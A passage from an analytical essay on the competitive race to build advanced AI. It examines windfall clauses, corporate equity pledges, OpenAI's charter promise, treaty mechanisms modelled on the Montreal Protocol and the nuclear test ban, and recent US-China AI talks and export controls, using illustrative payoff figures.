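| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader still comes out ahead even after giving up most of its prize, because it is far more likely to survive to collect the rest. But donating about 10%, the share owed on a $5 trillion profit under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, barely changes the danger.

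Developers could also sign early, before anyone knows who will lead. In Bova and colleagues' main case, which has two developers, the calculated risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. Pledging the whole prize removes that risk, and both developers expect to gain if they value donated profits at least about 60% as much as profits they keep. With five developers, the risk is 45%, and signing is worthwhile even if they value donated profits only a third as much. Bova and colleagues find this encouraging because the clause is most attractive where the race is most dangerous.

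The clause adds no safety if developers see donations as worthless, or if the leader is so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without losing the race. If the leader is that far ahead, the clause only loses it money. The model assumes that profits can be divided, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, like an assurance contract.

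Bova and colleagues conclude that developers who sign early would have no incentive to leave once they learned their positions. Their formulas imply the opposite for a leader that is far enough ahead. In the two-developer case, a leader that had pledged everything would get 0.6 under the clause, and would do better without it whenever its lead exceeded 0.3. If capabilities vary as the model assumes, that happens in about 72% of races. An early clause therefore needs enforcement strong enough to bind the developer that would gain most by leaving.

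### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI offers a careful rival help instead of money. It would drop out of the race if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, a careful leader would have one fewer competitor. But the charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would receive. In the example, a developer that drops out while its rival races gives up a payoff of 3 and gets 0, so it would want at least 37.5% of the winner's 8. A merger could provide that share, but a promise of assistance alone depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

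The promise is still in the charter, but OpenAI seems to give it little weight. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles but does not repeat the promise. Altman says only that there may be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before proceeding. In June, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guide its work. In its November statement, OpenAI wanted developers to keep competing under common standards, in a market where "many companies can succeed".

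The trigger has also become harder to apply. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought it had arrived. If he is right, no other project can reach AGI before OpenAI, and the promise has lapsed without anyone withdrawing it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI has not shown that its models meet that definition. A windfall clause avoids this dispute because it depends on profits, which an accountant can measure.

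### Proposals and commitments since 2025

The recent proposals would nearly all share with the public.

| Plan | What it would share | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, restructured in October 2025 | About 26% of OpenAI | Yes, the foundation owns the shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, October 2026 | 5% of Anthropic, and perhaps more as its value grows | Subject to stockholder approval when announced; further shares are at the board's discretion |
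| OpenAI's plan for a national fund, July 2026 | 5% of each leading American developer | No |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% of major AI companies | Only if Congress passes it |

OpenAI's plan to give the US government a stake in the company copies Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI* reports that Altman discussed the plan with Trump and with Sanders. It depended on other developers giving up a similar stake, and Finance.ua (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they would. In *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, Thubron (2026) relays the criticism that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are too unlike oil for the Alaskan model to fit.

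A 5% stake is far too small to change a race through financial incentives alone, but control might matter more. An owner with half the votes in every developer would earn the most if they all held back, and could order them to do so. But a government could also use its votes to speed up a race against foreign competitors. The stake the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 also came with no board seats.

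Anthropic's fund comes closest to a windfall clause, because its share of the company can grow as the company's value rises. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the board may add 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% for every 50% increase in value above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic had not explained how it would calculate the milestones. If the company's value rose tenfold and each 50% increase were measured from the previous milestone, the board could add 10%, for a total of 15%. If each increase were measured as half of the original baseline, it could add 36%, for a total of 41%.

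Anthropic also wholly owns the company that will hold the fund, so the shares stay under its control. It expects the fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, and a scheme that matches employees' donations to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good (The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* gives the breakdown). That is generous, but giving away the same 20% in every outcome would leave racing dominant in the example, with a payoff of 6.4 for racing alone and 4.8 for mutual restraint.

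The donations could still reduce the danger directly. According to OpenAI, the foundation that owns part of the company plans to fund independent model testing, safety research and biosecurity. Rivals benefit from such work, so they may value it more than other charity, as Bova and colleagues' model requires.

### Power, broken promises and new entrants

Money may be the easiest part of the prize to divide. Suppose the payoff of 8 for racing alone consists of 5 in money and 3 in power and prestige. A developer that races alone must then give its rival 40% of the money to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and more than 60% to make restraint dominant. If power and prestige made up 5 of the 8, even giving the rival all the money would not make restraint dominant.

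Some developers seem to care about leading for its own sake, or about who leads. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes Anthropic's remark "you can't do safety from second place". *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces much of the race to the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that distrusts its rival's judgement might want board seats or a veto over dangerous projects more than a dividend. Such powers are harder to design than a dividend, and even harder for the winner to accept.

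A winner may also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks and defiance, and Bova and colleagues add that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts. OpenAI's history suggests that such terms can disappear well before anyone wins. OpenAI originally capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its investment, which would have limited Microsoft's share of an enormous success. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that new investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure without caps. OpenAI restructured a year later. Another clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but that clause appears to have ended in April 2026, according to Willison (2026).

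In each case the parties changed the terms by agreement, as they were entitled to, but the public, which might have gained from the cap, had no say. Shares now are safer for a rival or a public body than a promise of money later. O'Keefe's legal toolkit also includes the option contract, in which one party makes an irrevocable offer that the other may accept later. A developer could give its rivals options to buy its shares at today's price. These would cost little if nobody won the race and be worth a great deal if somebody did. But a winner that could defy a court could also ignore an option.

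Paying developers that lose the race may encourage more companies to enter it. With a 40% share, a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 3.2 instead of 0, so a company with little chance of winning might open a laboratory just to join the pool. More developers generally make a race more dangerous. Paying the public discourages entry, because it shrinks the prize for every potential entrant. A pool could close its membership on a fixed date, but developers left outside would then have no share to lose by racing.

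A closed pool does the most to end the race in the example, but it would also be the hardest arrangement to make legal, because it would look a lot like a cartel. Companies that receive 40% of one another's profits have little reason to compete on price or quality, so customers could face higher prices or worse products. A court might well find the pool unlawful under the same competition rules that could prohibit a joint pause. A windfall clause carries less of this risk, since each company can sign it separately and none receives a rival's money.

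## Agreements between states

Governments can lawfully make agreements that a court might treat as a cartel if companies made them. But no court can force a government to comply, because international courts can generally hear a case only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction, and a state that loses can ignore the judgment. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating.

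A and B are now two states instead of two developers. The illustrative payoffs are the same, but they now include military power as well as profit. Each government can bind its own developers by law if it wants to, and negotiators have five main tools for making it want to.

| Tool | How it works | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for entry into force | Nobody has obligations until enough states have ratified | Protects early joiners from the 0 |
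| Trade restrictions on outsiders | Parties refuse to trade certain goods with states that stay out | Lowers the 8 |
| Payments or technology for joiners | Richer parties help the others comply | Raises the 6 for the recipient and lowers it for the payer |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Parties stop complying if another party cheats | Shortens the time for which a racer collects the 8 |
| Inspection | Parties or an agency check compliance | Brings the other responses forward and raises confidence |

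### How the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Parties then had a year to stop importing CFCs from states that had not joined, and later had to stop exporting to them. A state that stayed out could keep trading with parties only if it showed that it met the limits.

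The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India wanted money too. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover poorer countries' additional costs. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

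Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. Each ratification left the states outside the treaty with fewer trading partners, which made it more expensive for them to keep refusing. The threat to restrict trade was also credible, because without the restrictions factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the parties would have lost business and still not saved the ozone layer.

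The example shows the same tipping effect. Suppose treaty members refuse to sell advanced chips to a state that stays out, lowering that state's payoff by 4. If A has joined, B gets 4 for racing outside the treaty and 6 for joining. But if A has not joined, there is no treaty and no trade ban, so B still does better by racing. Joining is therefore B's better choice only if it is more than 60% confident that A will restrain. If the treaty takes effect only once both states ratify it, B doesn't have to commit first.

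A payment can persuade a state that values racing more to join the agreement. If B valued racing alone at 11, it would get 7 by doing so under the ban and would stay out of the agreement. With a payment of 1.5 from A, B gets 7.5 for restraint. A keeps 4.5, which is more than the 4 it would get by racing alone under the ban.

The ozone treaty was an easy case in one respect, because the world's largest economy stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and gain it about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries would have made their early cuts without a treaty. Barrett's mechanism better explains why reluctant states joined later than why the leading ones started.

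The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Scientists could sample the air without permission, but they still took about six years to discover the breach. An AI race might be over in that time, though the ozone layer could tolerate the delay.

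### A treaty that any of 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter threshold. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. Even if each state had independently been 95% likely to ratify, there would have been only about a 10% chance of all 44 doing so.

At the end of 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. No party to the treaty could offer these states enough to make up for losing the ability to test weapons they might want to test, and nobody threatened to ban trade with states that stayed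 out.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has partly succeeded even though it has not taken effect. Between 1999 and the end of 2025, no state except North Korea is known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion. The signatories also built a worldwide network of sensors that detected all six North Korean tests, but they cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. An AI treaty could likewise start monitoring before its limits become binding.

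### Where AI fits

| | CFCs | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lone racer gains | Modest profits once substitutes exist | Better weapons | Profits, military power and perhaps a permanent lead |
| What an outsider needs from the parties | Chemicals and export markets | Little that the treaty can withhold | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| How others detect cheating | Air samples, slowly | Seismic and other sensors, usually within hours | Access to data centres and records, with large gaps |
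| Which states matter most | Large producers and future consumers | 44 named states | The United States, China and the chip suppliers |

AI depends on trade, as CFCs did. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A coalition that included these suppliers could seriously harm a country outside it. But AI is closer to nuclear weapons in how much a country could gain from it. If a decisive lead raised the payoff for racing alone to 13, a trade ban would have to reduce the racer's payoff by at least 7 instead of 2.

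An AI treaty could take effect with far fewer states than the test ban needs, but a two-thirds threshold like Montreal's might fail because the United States could meet it alone. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in a data set of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed in 2025, and China hosted 15%. The treaty would therefore have to name both countries. This would give each a veto, but two vetoes would be much easier to manage than the test ban's 44.

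Helping states that join an agreement is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because AI assistance could strengthen a rival's military in a way that substitute refrigerants could not. Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War example of help that worked. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, which could use them without learning much about American weapons. AI safety techniques are not always so easy to separate from capabilities. Training models on human feedback, for instance, made them both better behaved and more capable. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could plant a back door in jointly built infrastructure.

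They are more hopeful about research on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits, and their work helped later arms control agreements. Such research could begin before two governments agree on any limit, and it would help them judge which limits they could enforce.

An AI treaty needs faster rules for reciprocal withdrawal than older treaties have. A party must give a year's notice to leave the Montreal Protocol, and would have to give six months' notice to leave the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty once that treaty is in force. Notice gives the other parties time to respond, but a state that had prepared in secret could use those months to extend its lead. Treaty law lets the other parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, and an AI treaty could state in advance which breaches would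 immediately release them from their obligations.

Treaty law has its own doctrine of changed circumstances, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), which O'Keefe lists alongside those for contracts. It normally covers only changes the parties did not foresee, so the drafters of an AI treaty would be wise to record that they expected rapid progress.

### Designs for an AI treaty

The designs published since 2025 differ most in how much development they would allow. In March 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, under which countries would put any project above a set amount of training compute under strict oversight and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted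 a much stricter agreement led by the United States and China. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Amodei's third step is the least detailed of these proposals, though it comes from the head of a frontier developer.

| Design | Limit | Verification | Offer | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
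| Conditional treaty | Oversight above a compute threshold | Audits by a network of national AI safety institutes | Projects that pass can continue | An order to pause |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | No training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Registered chips, monitored data centres and checks on research | Continued use of existing AI | Growing pressure on violators, with force as a last resort |
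| Red lines | Bans on specific uses and behaviours | Left to governments | None specified | None specified |
| Amodei's third step | Left to governments | Recognised as a serious difficulty | None specified | Continued export controls |

Scher and colleagues' limit is about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. This leaves a wide margin of safety, but both countries would have to give up the kind of training their leading developers do now. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, although it is much harder to monitor than chips, because reducing the compute needed for training would make the limit ineffective.

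In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a way to deter racing without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes a bid for dominance through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This would lower the payoff of 8. But a state that mistakes ordinary training for such a bid could start a war, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its projects. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

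### What the United States and China have agreed

Employees of the frontier developers asked for help before their chief executives did. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, senior staff at several laboratories described the competitive pressure that keeps each laboratory from slowing down alone. Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay and proposed coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Governments face the same pressure, since each can cite the other as its reason for going faster.

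The two governments have so far agreed on less ambitious things:

1. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep the models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).
2. In September, Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in the United States, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. The governments then announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical words apart from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).
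3. On 19 November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this.
4. They scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange could make both countries' models safer, and better knowledge of the danger might change how each government values racing. But neither government would learn from it whether the other was holding back.

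The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, which the victim might take for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

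Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. A modest step like a hotline can therefore come shortly before a real limit on weapons, but the two governments had already been negotiating a test ban for years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

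The military understanding is even harder to verify than a limit on training. In late November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it, and that the two still had to decide which operations count as major. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them might satisfy the wording. The understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

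Relations between the United States and China were fairly good at the start of December. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year, and the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. But the two countries were making slow progress on a memorandum to prevent military accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)), even though such a memorandum is far simpler than an agreement on AI.

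### How pacing looks from Beijing

Chinese officials support cooperation on AI safety in general. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Pacing had a worse reception. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI.

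The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's second step includes only democratic countries. China enters in the third, when the others may already have written the standards. On 16 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, promised to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" (etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026)). The ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but is also willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

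Negotiators could easily meet part of this objection by including China in drafting the limits, even if they verified American developers first. The other part, that pacing would preserve an American lead, is harder to answer because Amodei presents it as an advantage. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. A state that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind unless it gets something in return.

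### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which limit sales of advanced chips (Amodei). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On this view, the controls keep China far enough behind that American developers can slow down without being overtaken.

The argument depends on the size of the lead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate covers only public models, so it excludes any that either side has not released. If American progress has since doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month lead now represents as much progress as a 14-month lead did before.

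Suppose the leading American developer would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed and its closest Chinese rival in 19. If the rival keeps going, the American developer can delay by at most seven months without falling behind. The table shows how this limit changes if export controls slow the rival or push it to move faster. The 12 months and the rates are illustrative.

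| Chinese pace compared with today's | Months until the rival arrives | Longest delay the American developer can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 17.3 | 5.3 months |
| 100% | 19 | 7 months |
| 80% | 23.8 | 11.8 months |
| 50% | 38 | 26 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Based on the figures in the table, controls would have to slow China by about 21% to allow one extra year, and by about 47% to allow two. Otherwise, China would have to agree to slow down as well. The table may be too pessimistic, because if China copies American models, a slowdown by American developers would slow China too.

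The evidence on whether export controls slow China is mixed. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but also that China is ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Critics of export controls expect them to have this effect. If China succeeds, it will depend less on foreign suppliers, and a future treaty will lose its most powerful threat.

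Falling behind can also make a rival less careful. In the windfall-clause model, the runner-up cuts safety to stay in contention, and participants in the AI race experiment tended to choose unsafe development more often when behind. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel there, reported by VOA, that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A small lead may therefore be the worst case, because the leader is afraid to slow down and the rival still thinks it can win.

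The evidence that export controls destroy trust is mixed. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted shipments of advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could have rented them (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China threatened countermeasures and can restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. Yet Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome and promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The controls evidently don't prevent talks about a hotline. Inspections of Chinese data centres would require far more trust, and nobody has tested whether China would accept them while the controls remain.

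A more basic weakness is that the controls do not reward restraint. States could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the treaty or by meeting its limits, but China cannot escape the chip controls by slowing its AI development. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, so China would get them by waiting. For the controls to work as Barrett describes, the United States would have to offer access to chips in exchange for restraint that it could verify.

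Selling chips under such a deal would be risky because China could keep them and then race. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres abroad would be safer because the owner could switch it off after a breach. The November rule moves away from the rental approach by restricting remote access regardless of what China does about safety. The United States could use a lead to slow down only if its government wanted to, and Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
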